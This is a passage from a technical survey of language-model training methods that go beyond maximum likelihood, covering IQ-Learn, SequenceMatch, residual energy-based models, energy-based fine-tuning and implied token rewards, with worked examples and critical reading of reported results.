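because everything after the first V(s₀) cancels. This telescoping argument comes from ValueDICE, an earlier method by Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*. The path can come from any policy, including the expert's, so the loss needs no samples from the model.

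With the χ² choice of φ, the loss for one demonstrated token is

−[ Q(s, a) − γV(s′) ] + ¼[ Q(s, a) − γV(s′) ]² + V(s) − γV(s′).

The two γV(s′) terms outside the square cancel, and Q(s, a) − V(s) is log π(a | s). This leaves

−log π(a | s) + ¼[ Q(s, a) − γV(s′) ]².

### Likelihood with a temporal-difference penalty

Wulfmeier and colleagues give the entropy bonus a weight λ and write the loss as

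−log π(a | s) + λ[ V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′) ]².

Since V(s) + log π(a | s) = Q(s, a), this is the loss above without the factor of ¼, whose removal only rescales λ. Setting λ = 0 gives MLE. In reinforcement learning, a gap between value estimates at successive steps is called a temporal difference, so Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the method as MLE with temporal-difference regularisation. Garg and colleagues had already derived an equivalent loss for training without samples. Wulfmeier and colleagues make its connection to MLE explicit and test it on language models.

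Suppose three tokens can follow prefix s, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the demonstration continues with the first. Then V(s) = log(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.41. The demonstrated token has log-probability 2 − 2.41 = −0.41, or a probability of 67%. With V(s′) = 3, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2 − 2.7)² = 0.05, and the loss is 0.46. MLE would raise the demonstrated token's logit by 0.33 times the step size. The penalty adds another 0.14 because Q(s, a) is lower than γV(s′). The penalty also lowers V(s′), so the loss at one token affects the logits at the next prefix.

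But the penalty need not change the policy. Adding 0.7 to all three logits would reduce the penalty to zero without changing any probabilities, although it would also raise V(s), which affects the penalty for the preceding token. Wulfmeier and colleagues set V to zero at the end of a text. Working backwards from there, one can shift the logits at each prefix so that every penalty in the text is zero. V(s) then equals the discounted sum of the −log π losses on the remaining tokens.

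This works whenever each prefix has only one continuation in the data, as is common in SFT datasets. A network that could shift its logits freely at every prefix would learn the same policy as under MLE. A real network uses the same weights at every prefix, so the penalty in effect also trains it to predict from the prefix how surprising the rest of the text will be. Any benefit would then come from what the network learns by making this prediction.

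The penalty affects the policy more directly when a prefix has several continuations in the data. It pulls Q(s, a) towards γV(s′), which raises the probability of tokens that lead to more varied text. By contrast, the procedure that Cao and colleagues proposed to counter entropy drift lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high entropy. Even if the text ends after the next token, the penalty makes the optimal distribution flatter than the data. With λ = 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes 58/42 and a 99/1 split becomes 98/2. Like GEM, the method gets some of its diversity by moving away from the data distribution.

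### What append-only text leaves of the method

Wulfmeier and colleagues motivate the method with KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), the forward KL between occupancy measures, although they call it the "reverse KL". Sun showed that when a model can only append tokens, this divergence differs from the MLE loss only in giving less weight to later tokens.

The occupancy of a prefix and its next token is (1 − γ)γᵗ times the probability of the text up to and including that token, where t is the number of tokens before it. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, and the token at position k appears in the sum for every later position too. Its total weight is

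(1 − γ)( γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + … ) = γᵏ.

With γ = 0.99, the 200th token counts about 14% as much as the first. Cundy and Ermon obtain the same result by taking a limit of their own objective.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that the IQ-Learn objective for text is the SFT likelihood if γ = 1 and φ(r) = r. In the derivation above, the penalty comes entirely from the r²/4 term in φ, so removing that term leaves only −log π. Choosing the χ² divergence and adding the temporal-difference penalty are therefore the same change to MLE, and any gain over MLE from training on a fixed dataset has to come from it.

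### SequenceMatch and the backspace action

Occupancy matching is more useful if the model can return to a prefix it has left. In SequenceMatch, Cundy and Ermon add a backspace action that deletes the last token, so a model that has written a bad token can go back to a prefix like those in the data. They show that appending tokens and deleting them from the end are the only edits that do not require the model to reprocess earlier text.

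Real text contains no backspaces, so the algorithm adds some by inserting, with a small probability, a random token followed by a backspace. For example, "The cat sat" might become "The cat purple [backspace] sat". The target after "The cat" is still "sat", so the model learns to delete "purple" but not to write it. Random tokens aren't inserted during generation, so training differs slightly from generation, but Cundy and Ermon still got better results with these examples than without them.

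SequenceMatch also uses a different divergence, the χ² divergence between the data and an equal mixture of the data and the model's output. Doubling it gives

Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)² / (ρ_E + ρ_π),

the Le Cam divergence that appeared with RAL, applied here to occupancy measures. The optimal reward is 2(ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which always lies between −2 and 2. With the plain χ² divergence, it falls without limit when the policy produces something the expert never does.

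Over finished texts, this divergence is the same for the model that covers AA and BB and the one that always writes AA. Over occupancy measures it differs, because they also include the first token by itself, and the collapsed model gets that token's distribution wrong. With γ = 0.9, the mixture divergence is 0.30 for the covering model and 0.33 for the collapsed one.

The mixture includes the model's own output, so SequenceMatch needs rollouts. It applies the squared penalty to both generated and real text and splits the telescoping sum between the two. A buffer holds 1,000 generated texts, and training uses each about eight times before replacing it. Training starts with only the MLE loss, which still makes up a fifth of the total after the SequenceMatch loss reaches its full weight.

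### SequenceMatch on web text

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on web text, training a small set of added weights and the layer that produces the logits. The model generated 256-token continuations of 256-token passages, sampling at temperature 1.

Their main measure was MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues developed. It uses a language model to convert human and generated texts into vectors, sorts the vectors into clusters, and counts the texts in each cluster to give two histograms, P for human text and M for generated text. If R is a mixture of the two, KL(P‖R) is high when generated texts miss clusters that human texts occupy, and KL(M‖R) is high when generated texts fill clusters where human texts are rare. MAUVE maps each divergence to a number between 0 and 1, traces a curve as the proportions of the mixture change, and takes the area under it. Identical histograms score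 1. The measure cannot distinguish texts within a cluster, so it gives little indication of whether a sentence is true.

| Training or sampling | MAUVE | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.85 | 0.56 | 6.99 |
| MLE, contrastive sampling | 0.86 | 0.35 | – |
| MLE with unlikelihood loss | 0.89 | 0.57 | 7.10 |
| MLE with backspaces | 0.84 | 0.56 | 7.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 0.56 | 7.13 |

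SequenceMatch's text was closer to human text than MLE's, as measured by MAUVE, and no less diverse. The margins of error are 0.02 to 0.03, so SequenceMatch's lead over MLE is fairly clear. Its lead is not clear over the unlikelihood loss, which penalises repetition. These margins come from two sets of samples and do not cover variation between training runs.

Adding backspaces to MLE did not help, so the backspace action alone does not explain the gain. No model in the comparison used the new loss without backspaces, so it is unclear whether the loss would help without them.

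SequenceMatch's slightly higher perplexity amounts to 0.02 nats per token, or 5 nats over 256 tokens, so a typical real text of that length is about 160 times less probable under SequenceMatch than under MLE. SequenceMatch's samples nevertheless resemble human text more closely than MLE's, as measured by MAUVE.

Cundy and Ermon also appended a random token to several prompts, and the model usually deleted it immediately. In the one exception they report, the random token "operations" happened to fit, and the model continued with "manager Michael McLaughlin said". But the model had been trained to delete random tokens using inserted noise, and its own errors are usually more plausible than a random word and so harder to detect.

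### Arithmetic and other short answers

The arithmetic task is a better test of this, because a wrong digit looks much like a right one. The model was trained on 5,000 questions that involved adding or subtracting numbers in various bases. SequenceMatch reached 85–90% accuracy, beating both plain MLE and MLE on data with inserted noise. Without inserted noise, its advantage was small, because it had no examples of how to use the backspace. Inserting random digits also improved MLE, but inserting random tokens from the whole vocabulary did not.

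The choice of divergence also affected the results. A version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence reached only 60%, and its gradient spiked frequently. The φ for this divergence is undefined for rewards below −log 2, so the researchers had to replace part of it with a straight line.

In four examples, Cundy and Ermon added wrong digits to the start of an answer, and the model deleted them every time. The paper reports that three of the final answers are correct, but only two of the printed answers are.

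Results on three other tasks are in the same direction, though with wide margins of error. In the table, noise replaces or precedes a token 20% of the time.

| Task | MLE | MLE with noise and backspaces | SequenceMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation (BLEU) | 31 ± 2 | 34 ± 2 | 36 ± 4 |
| Multiplication (accuracy) | 49% ± 4 | 50% ± 3 | 56% ± 4 |
| Prime factors (accuracy) | 4% ± 3 | 6% ± 3 | 8% ± 4 |

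A training step on texts of 1,024 tokens, including sampling, took about five times as long as with MLE. Cundy and Ermon note that separate hardware could generate the samples in parallel, which would shorten training but not reduce the total computation.

### Quality and diversity without rollouts

Wulfmeier and colleagues mostly avoided this overhead by using the version of IQ-Learn that trains only on demonstrations. They fine-tuned all the weights of T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and XSUM (one-sentence news summaries). They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8K, TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts) and WMT22 (an English–German translation dataset with 285 million examples).

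For T5, IQ-Learn improved task performance slightly over MLE and produced larger gains in diversity, as measured by Self-BLEU. Accuracy on GSM8K improved more clearly than summary quality. Larger models performed better but gave less varied outputs, so the trade-off between quality and diversity mattered more as model size increased.

The researchers also trained an MLE baseline with a bonus for the entropy of each next-token distribution, since any entropy bonus might make outputs more diverse. Its performance fell sharply as the bonus grew, and on XSUM a weight of 0.1 ruined the large MLE model. They suggest that IQ-Learn does better because it accounts for the entropy of the whole continuation. This explanation fits the penalty, in which V(s′) carries information about later tokens back to earlier ones. A bonus at each step rewards uncertainty even where only one token makes sense.

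With PaLM 2, IQ-Learn's advantage was clearest at low sampling temperatures. At lower accuracy, MLE matched or beat it on part of the trade-off curve between quality and diversity. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested only one value of λ per task in this comparison.

IQ-Learn helped most when data were scarce. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, MLE's performance peaked and then declined during training, while IQ-Learn's did not. The entropy bonus did not prevent this decline. On GSM8K, the gains persisted across dataset sizes. One would expect an additional prediction task to reduce overfitting, even if the model learned nothing about its own mistakes.

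All of these models are small by current standards, and follow-up work has not always used the same loss. *Beyond Imitation* goes up to 8 billion parameters, but trains its initial models with ordinary SFT and uses the IQ-Learn theory to justify extracting a reward from them. Wiliński and colleagues cite Wulfmeier and colleagues as a precedent but train with an adversarial discriminator. Neither study tests whether the gains from the penalty hold up in larger models. *Language Model Distillation* (2025) approaches distillation through temporal-difference imitation learning.

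### Computing cost and the instability of GAIL

The table gives the time for one training step in milliseconds. Methods that use rollouts need the sampling time in addition to the update.

| Operation | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

Without rollouts, IQ-Learn took 4% longer than MLE on the smallest model, 44% longer on the middle one and 31% longer on the largest. GAIL with sampling took almost five times as long as MLE on the smallest model. These times depend heavily on the hardware and code.

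GAIL was also much harder to train. With T5, it had to start from a model already fine-tuned with MLE, and with PaLM 2 it was very hard to stabilise at all. Part of the problem is that a language model controls when its text ends. If the reward is −0.5 for every token, stopping after one token gives a total of −0.5 and writing twenty gives −10, so the model learns to stop immediately. If the reward is +0.5 for every token, the model learns to continue for as long as it can.

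Wulfmeier and colleagues used positive rewards. On XSUM, their GAIL model often wrote summaries of the maximum length, and ROUGE scores fell. Adding an MLE loss fixed this. IQ-Learn already includes an MLE term, which probably explains much of its stability.

### Online data and exposure bias

Wulfmeier and colleagues present IRL as a way to reduce compounding errors, because it optimises each token for its effect on the future. However, their main version computes every loss on two consecutive prefixes of a demonstration, so the loss doesn't reflect errors the model would make after writing a token that differs from the demonstrated one. In control tasks, demonstrations also show where actions lead, but a language model gains nothing from this because the result of appending a token is already known.

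An online version of IQ-Learn adds the model's own samples to the penalty. On GSM8K with T5-base, it was only slightly more accurate than the offline version, but its outputs were considerably more diverse. Online data also affected the correlation between recovered rewards and task metrics. For translation, online data did not improve BLEU scores on the test set.

| λ | No online data | 10% online | 20% online |
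|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MLE) | 32.34 | 32.77 | 32.31 |
| 0.05 | 34.84 | 34.50 | 34.40 |
| 0.1 | 34.51 | 34.56 | 34.54 |
| 0.9 | 34.35 | 34.41 | 33.99 |

The online samples affect training only through the penalty, so they should have no effect when λ = 0. The differences in the first row therefore give a rough idea of the noise. The penalty raised BLEU by about two points across a wide range of λ, whether or not the model trained on its own output, so experience of its own mistakes cannot account for this gain.

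Wulfmeier and colleagues explain the small effect of online data with a toy problem. An agent moves along a corridor and takes the wrong action 10% of the time, but its demonstrations contain no mistakes. When the agent could return to the corridor after a mistake, online training raised its success rate by more than 11% over offline training. When it could not return, the difference was small and within the margin of error. They argue that text is like the second case because a model cannot return to an earlier prefix by appending tokens. They point to Cundy and Ermon's backspace as a remedy.

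The analogy is only partly right, because a model can also correct a mistake later in the text without deleting it, which has no equivalent in the toy problem. Short answers to GSM8K questions may leave little room for such corrections.

Evidence from control tasks suggests that regularisation may explain some of the offline gains. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that ValueDICE can reduce to behavioural cloning when it trains only on demonstrations. Behavioural cloning with weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, also nearly matched the expert. IQ-Learn keeps its squared penalty and so does not reduce to plain cloning, but the language experiments lack a similar control. Wulfmeier and colleagues compare IQ-Learn with only one kind of regularised MLE, which uses an entropy bonus, so weight decay or label smoothing might achieve some of the same improvement.

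They do report larger gains on datasets with longer target texts, as expected if the method reduced compounding errors. But the gains could also arise because longer texts give the model more to overfit and V more future tokens to predict. A direct test would compare the model's error on its own prefixes with its error on real ones, as Arora and colleagues did for GPT-2. Without that test, the offline results are good evidence that the method is a useful regulariser but weak evidence that it reduces exposure bias.

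## Matching features and energies of whole sequences

Unlike offline IQ-Learn, residual energy-based models and energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT) use text that the model generates. Both start from a model already trained with MLE, and neither trains two networks against each other, the setup that made GANs unstable. A residual energy-based model trains a classifier and leaves the generator fixed. EBFT trains the generator, using features from a fixed network.

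### Residual energy-based models

An energy-based model gives each whole text x a number U(x), its energy, and makes texts with low energy likely. Training one from nothing is hard, because the normalising constant is a sum over every possible text. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, therefore keep an ordinary language model π fixed and learn only a correction to it:

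P(x) = π(x) exp( −U(x) ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose π can write only three texts.

| Text | π(x) | Energy | π(x) exp(−U(x)) | P(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.184 | 18% |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 29% |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.544 | 53% |

To sample from P, the algorithm draws many candidates from π and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−U). The second step does not use π(x), because π(x) has already determined how often each text appears among the candidates. If ten candidates contain A five times, B three times and C twice, the algorithm picks each text with exactly the probability in the last column.

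Noise-contrastive estimation trains the energy network to classify texts as real or as samples from π. This is the GAN discriminator's objective with D(x) = σ(−U(x)). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the optimum is exp(−U(x)) = p(x)/π(x), so P equals the data distribution. In the AA/BB example, the model that draws its tokens independently gives each of the four texts probability 0.25. The optimal energy is −0.69 for AA and BB and infinite for AB and BA, so reweighting removes the invalid texts and keeps both real ones, which further MLE training of that generator could not do.

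Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, point out that a GAN uses its discriminator only during training, whereas theirs improves the output of a fixed generator. Because the generator is fixed, the classifier's task stays the same throughout training. They also found that classifiers with access to the generator's training corpus could reliably recognise the output of the language models of the time, so an energy had something to correct. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) applies the same training to diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once, and uses the energy to capture how those tokens depend on one another.

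### What reweighting gains and costs

Deng and colleagues gave their models 120 tokens of a news article or novel and had them generate the next 40. For the news articles, crowd workers also compared continuations of 333 passages. The last column shows the share of these passages for which more workers preferred that row's model than preferred the base model, counting ties as losses for that row's model.

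| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on news | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 203M | 17.6 | – |
| Larger language model | 408M | 15.7 | 46.8% |
| Base with left-to-right energy | 406M | 15.6 | 52.9% |
| Base with bidirectional energy | 328M | 14.6 | 56.3% |
| Base with larger, pretrained bidirectional energy | 558M | 14.0 | 58.9% |

A left-to-right energy network gained no more than an ordinary language model of the same total size. The advantage came from bidirectional networks, which score finished texts and can therefore use later tokens to interpret earlier ones. A language model that writes from left to right cannot do this. The workers had no clear preference for the larger language model, despite its much lower perplexity, so their preference for the bidirectional models is useful evidence separate from perplexity. That preference is modest, however,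 and in another comparison the workers preferred human text to the output of the best energy-based model.

These perplexities are estimates, because Z has too many terms to compute exactly. The team estimated Z from 100,000 samples per prefix and warned that the result could be biased. At the final token, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates agreed well with its result.

For the human evaluation, the sampler drew 10,000 candidates for every 40-token continuation, which meant generating 400,000 tokens and running the energy network 10,000 times. The sampler can generate the candidates in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

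The number of candidates also limits how far reweighting can change the model. A sampler that chooses among n candidates can raise the probability of a text at most n-fold. With a deeper base model, one bidirectional energy network lowered perplexity from 14.9 to 12.4, a gain of 0.18 nats per token. Over 40 tokens, this gain makes a typical real continuation about 1,500 times as likely, which a sampler with 10,000 candidates can achieve. For a text of 400 tokens, the same gain per token would require more than 10³¹ candidates.

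Reweighting also depends on a good base model. If π almost never generates a sensible continuation, there are few good samples to choose from. The classifier's task is then too easy, since it only has to detect obvious flaws. Deng and colleagues say that in practice their method mostly reduces the weight of the worst samples.

### Matching the average features of a continuation

A developer can avoid this search by building the correction into the model's weights. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning in general as work done during training that reduces search on later inputs, sometimes to a single sample. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) introduced one such method, EBFT, in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*.

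Let φ(x, y) be a vector of features that describes a prefix x and its continuation y. EBFT compares the average features of generated and real continuations:

L = E over prefixes x of ‖ E over ŷ from π of [ φ(x, ŷ) ] − E over y from p of [ φ(x, y) ] ‖².

Jelassi and colleagues call a model feature-calibrated if this loss is zero. How closely such a model matches the data depends on the features. In the AA/BB example, suppose the only feature is the number of As. The data average one A per text, and so does the model that draws each token independently with equal probability. The model is feature-calibrated even though half of its texts never occur in the data. A second feature that equals 1 when the two tokens match would reveal the difference, since its average is 1 in the data and 0.5 under the model.

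EBFT takes its features from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. The features are the last token's activations at three layers, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, with each layer's activations scaled to length 1. The averages of a few thousand features do not determine a distribution over every possible eight-token continuation, so calibration does not strictly imply that π = p. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that the features are close to rich enough for it to do so.

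A corpus usually contains only one real continuation of a prefix, so nobody can compute the average features of real continuations. On average, the squared distance to the features of that one continuation exceeds L by the variance of the real features. Training cannot change this variance, so the gradient is still correct on average. But the measured loss is never zero, even for a perfect model. It can rank models on the same data, but it does not show how far any of them is from calibration.

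### Alignment and diversity

Differentiating the loss gives a REINFORCE update in which each sampled continuation ŷ has the reward

r(ŷ) = 2 φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ) · E over ỹ from π of [ φ(ỹ) ],

leaving out the prefix for brevity. The first term, alignment, is high if the sample resembles the real continuation y. The second, the diversity term, subtracts reward if the sample resembles what the model usually writes. In practice, the algorithm replaces the expectation with an average over the other samples for the same prefix.

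Suppose the real continuation has features (0.8, 0.6), and the model can write either A, with features (1, 0), or B, with features (0, 1). The table shows what happens when the model draws two samples.

| Samples | Alignment | Diversity penalty | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1.6 and 1.6 | 2 and 2 | −0.4 and −0.4 |
| A and B | 1.6 and 1.2 | 0 and 0 | 1.6 and 1.2 |

A is closer to the real continuation, but writing it twice earns less than writing A and B once each.

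The penalty makes this a distribution-matching method. If human writers choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, alignment alone is highest when the model always writes A, just as with the exact-match score for translations. With the penalty included, the optimum is 60/40. EBFT can optionally multiply the penalty by a coefficient α. At α = 0.5 the optimum becomes 70/30, and at α = 0.2 or below the model always writes A.

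For coding questions, one training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm takes texts of up to 1,024 tokens from the dataset and cuts each one at every eighth token to obtain many prefixes.
2. The model writes four continuations of eight tokens for each prefix. A special attention mask lets it continue all the prefixes of a text in parallel.
3. The frozen network computes features for the generated continuations and the real one.
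4. Each continuation receives its reward, minus a baseline calculated from the other samples.
5. REINFORCE updates the model. Most runs also add the ordinary MLE loss with a small weight γ, such as 0.03 or 0.1.

If a KL penalty is added to hold the model near its starting point q, the optimum has the form q(y | x) exp(−wₓ · φ(x, y)), where wₓ is a vector of weights for that prefix. This is a residual energy-based model whose energy is a weighted sum of features. Jelassi and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments, so the formula explains the method's name but may not accurately describe the models they trained. The formula also generalises Braverman and colleagues' correction for entropy drift, which adjusts a single statistic, the model's own log-probability.

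### Whitening and the χ² divergence

Some features vary much more than others, and many are correlated, so a few directions can dominate the loss. EBFT therefore whitens the features, which means rescaling them to even out these directions. With μ_p and μ_π for the average features of real and generated continuations, the loss for a prefix becomes

( μ_p − μ_π )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ_p − μ_π ), where Σ = E over ŷ from π of [ φ(ŷ) φ(ŷ)ᵀ ].

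This is never more than the χ² divergence Σ_y ( p(y) − π(y) )² / π(y), and it equals that divergence if every possible continuation has its own feature. This χ² divergence has the model's probabilities in the denominator, whereas the one in IQ-Learn has the expert's. When the two distributions are close, half of this χ² divergence is approximately the forward KL. If the data is split 60/40 between two continuations and the model is split 50/50, half the χ² divergence is 0.0200 and the forward KL is 0.0201. If the data is split 99/1 instead, the values are 0.48 and 0.64.

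Whitened feature matching should therefore behave roughly like MLE on whole continuations, at least near the optimum. The actual algorithm is further from this ideal because it estimates Σ from only four samples, although there are thousands of features. Jelassi and colleagues show that whitening then makes any two different samples orthogonal, however similar they are. The diversity term therefore detects only exact duplicates and treats a paraphrase as entirely new. A continuation that appears once among the four samples gets no diversity penalty, and one that appears twice gets a penalty of 1.33.

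The researchers also replaced the alignment term, which was too weak without adjustment, with twice the cosine of the angle between the whitened features. If all four samples differ, the squares of the four cosines always sum to one. The rewards therefore favour the samples nearest the real continuation but do not show whether any of them is near it. The whitened version worked much better than the version without whitening, although the paper acknowledges that it does not minimise an explicit loss.

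### Results on code and translation

The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. In the RLVR baseline, the model received a reward when its program passed all the unit tests. Accuracy in the table is an average over three programming benchmarks, and pass@16 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Validation cross-entropy is the average MLE loss on held-out text, and feature loss is the squared distance described above, without whitening.

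| Training | Greedy accuracy | pass@16 | Validation cross-entropy | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| RLVR | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 52.4% | 74.9% | 0.389 | 0.402 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT clearly beat SFT and did at least as well as RLVR without running any tests. Its lead over RLVR is too small to mean much. The figures are the best results for each method, without margins of error, and the researchers tried nine combinations of α and γ for EBFT but only two batch sizes for RLVR. EBFT also trained on samples drawn at temperature 0.6, the same temperature used in the pass@16 test, whereas RLVR trained on samples drawn at 1.0. On problems in eight programming languages other than Python, RLVR scored slightly higher than EBFT, with 53.1% to 52.4%. SFT scored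 46.5%, below the original model's 50.6%.

RLVR's cross-entropy is high partly because the set-up had no KL penalty. Comparing methods by feature loss also favors EBFT, which trains on the same features.

A second experiment used 40,000 files of Python code without questions or tests, which ruled out RLVR. EBFT reached 54.8% greedy accuracy and 76.9% on pass@16, compared with 50.4% and 74.7% for SFT. Yet the two methods had almost the same cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501) and feature loss (0.320 and 0.321), so neither measure of fidelity to the data accounts for EBFT's higher accuracy.

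For translation, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100,000 sentence pairs, using four-token continuations, and used BLEU as the reward for RLVR. COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, averaged 0.725 for EBFT, 0.717 for SFT and 0.697 for RLVR. EBFT's lead over SFT came entirely from noisy Reddit comments, where it scored 0.737 and SFT scored 0.703. SFT was slightly ahead on a general test set (0.747 to 0.740) and on film subtitles (0.701 to 0.700). EBFT's average lead disappeared when the researchers kept the best of 16 translations, with both methods averaging 0.795.

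Jelassi and colleagues also describe EBFT's output as more faithful to the source. In one example, RLVR turned "there are no more available rooms" into a French sentence that says there are more rooms, while EBFT kept the negation. But they also present EBFT's version of "What a way for spring training to end" as a clean translation, although it begins "Quel bonheur" ("What happiness"). Selected examples cannot show how often a model departs from its source.

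EBFT also improved larger models. Greedy accuracy on the HumanEval programming benchmark rose from about 35% to 49% with 1.5 billion parameters, from 37% to 60% with 3 billion and from 55% to 69% with 7 billion. The scaling experiment compared each model only with itself before EBFT, so it does not show whether EBFT still outperforms SFT or RLVR at larger sizes.

### Why did cross-entropy fall below SFT's?

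On the programming questions, EBFT reached a cross-entropy of 0.207 and SFT only 0.289, even though SFT minimises cross-entropy directly. This is partly because EBFT's best runs include the MLE loss. Cross-entropy fell to about 0.21 with that loss included (γ = 0.1) and to about 0.25 with feature matching alone, which is still lower than with SFT.

Jelassi and colleagues attribute the result to the link between whitening and the χ² divergence. This could explain why feature matching lowers cross-entropy, but not why it would do so more than minimising cross-entropy directly. The explanation should also apply to the unstructured code, where EBFT had no meaningful advantage. In the paper's more detailed comparison of settings on that dataset, SFT had the lowest cross-entropy.

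SFT may simply have been undertrained or overfitted. EBFT updated its weights after every 16 training texts and SFT after every 64 or 128, although EBFT took smaller steps. Comparing their losses on the training data would show which problem occurred. If SFT's training loss is also higher than EBFT's, SFT needs more or better optimisation. If it is lower, SFT has overfitted, and regularisation or earlier stopping might close the gap.

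The SFT model might also be too confident or not confident enough. A developer could test this by choosing a single sampling temperature for it on some held-out text and measuring its cross-entropy on the rest. If the cross-entropy fell to EBFT's level, EBFT would have improved the model's calibration more than its ability to predict the next token.

Some of the reported figures also need checking. On translation, one epoch of SFT raised validation cross-entropy from 1.870 to 2.647, yet the main SFT baseline scored 1.782. SFT minimises this loss, so a rise that large is strange unless the measurement covers tokens that SFT did not train on. For the programming questions, an appendix gives EBFT 0.326 and SFT 0.408 instead of 0.207 and 0.289. EBFT is lower in both sets, but the paper does not explain why the figures differ.

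The features may matter less than the method's name suggests. Randomizing the feature network's weights reduced performance only modestly, and features from a 7B model worked no better than those from the 1.5B model. Even a random network tends to give similar features to continuations that share tokens, so a reward for token overlap with the real continuation would be a useful control. Training with a constant reward, as Choshen and colleagues did for translation, would show how much of the accuracy gain comes from sharpening.

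### Short rollouts and slow updates

EBFT trains the model on its own text, but each rollout starts from a real prefix and lasts only eight tokens. The model therefore gets little practice at continuing after its own mistakes, and none at recovering hundreds of tokens later. The feature loss stayed below SFT's on continuations much longer than eight tokens, and the gap widened with length. This is encouraging, but the cause could be fewer early mistakes rather than better recovery from them. Arora and colleagues' test would show whether EBFT reduces exposure bias.

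The method is also slow. On the programming questions, one epoch of SFT took half an hour on a single GPU, while one epoch of EBFT took about 36 hours with code that Jelassi and colleagues call under-optimised. RLVR took about 28 hours on two GPUs. The researchers recommend using EBFT after ordinary training and have not tested it on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines verifiable rewards with human demonstrations, already cites EBFT, but no one seems to have independently replicated EBFT yet. The cross-entropy result would be a good one to replicate first, since a well-tuned SFT baseline takes little compute to run.

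## The reward implied by a model trained on demonstrations

Most of the rewards discussed so far come from outside the policy, for example from BLEU, a discriminator or a frozen feature network. IQ-Learn instead computes its reward from the policy's own logits. The same formula works for any language model, including one trained with plain MLE, so every SFT model implies a reward for each token. Several groups have tried to use this implied reward for further training or to judge text.

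### Reading a reward off the logits

As in IQ-Learn, the logit of token a after prefix s serves as Q(s, a), and the log-sum-exp of all the logits at s serves as the value V(s), which is zero once the text has ended. The reward for the token is then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′),

where s′ is the prefix after appending a. Subtracting the value of the next prefix removes the reward still to come and leaves the part that belongs to the token itself.

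Suppose a model completes "The film was" with exactly two tokens, and γ = 1. The logits for the first token are 1 for "not" and 0 for "very". The logits for the second token are 2 for "good" and 0 for "bad" after "not", and 1 for both after "very". V is then 1.313 for the prompt, 2.127 after "not" and 1.693 after "very".

| Response | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Total reward | Log-probability |
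|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 1 − 2.127 = −1.127 | 2 | 0.873 | −0.440 |
| not bad | 1 − 2.127 = −1.127 | 0 | −1.127 | −2.440 |
| very good | 0 − 1.693 = −1.693 | 1 | −0.693 | −2.006 |
| very bad | 0 − 1.693 = −1.693 | 1 | −0.693 | −2.006 |

Each total exceeds the log-probability by 1.313, the value of the prompt. This holds for responses of any length. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] = V(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

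because the values of all the later prefixes cancel. V(s₀) depends only on the prompt, so the implied reward ranks complete answers to one prompt exactly by their likelihood. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same identity with a reference model included. V(s₀) drops out when they compare two answers to the same prompt, which is why DPO never has to compute it.

### The best policy for this reward

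Suppose a developer now trains a new policy π′ on the implied reward, with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The objective is

E over y from π′ of [ log π(y | x) + V(s₀) ] + H(π′) = V(s₀) − KL(π′‖π),

which is highest when π′ = π. The optimum is therefore the SFT model itself.

With an entropy weight of β, the optimum is proportional to π(y | x)^(1/β). At β = 0.5, the probability of "not good" in the example rises from 64% to 90%, and without an entropy bonus the model always writes "not good". At these settings, the implied reward only sharpens the distribution. Choshen and colleagues achieved the same effect in translation with a constant reward. Any improvement beyond sharpening has to come from another source of information or from the way training departs from this ideal.

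### What demonstrations leave undetermined

If both logits after "not" in the film example rise by 3, the probabilities and the MLE loss stay the same. But the reward for "not" falls from −1.127 to −4.127, and the reward for "good" after it rises from 2 to 5. At every prefix, MLE leaves undetermined a constant added to all the logits, so a token's implied reward is partly arbitrary. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) proposes a training method that uses this constant to define an energy.

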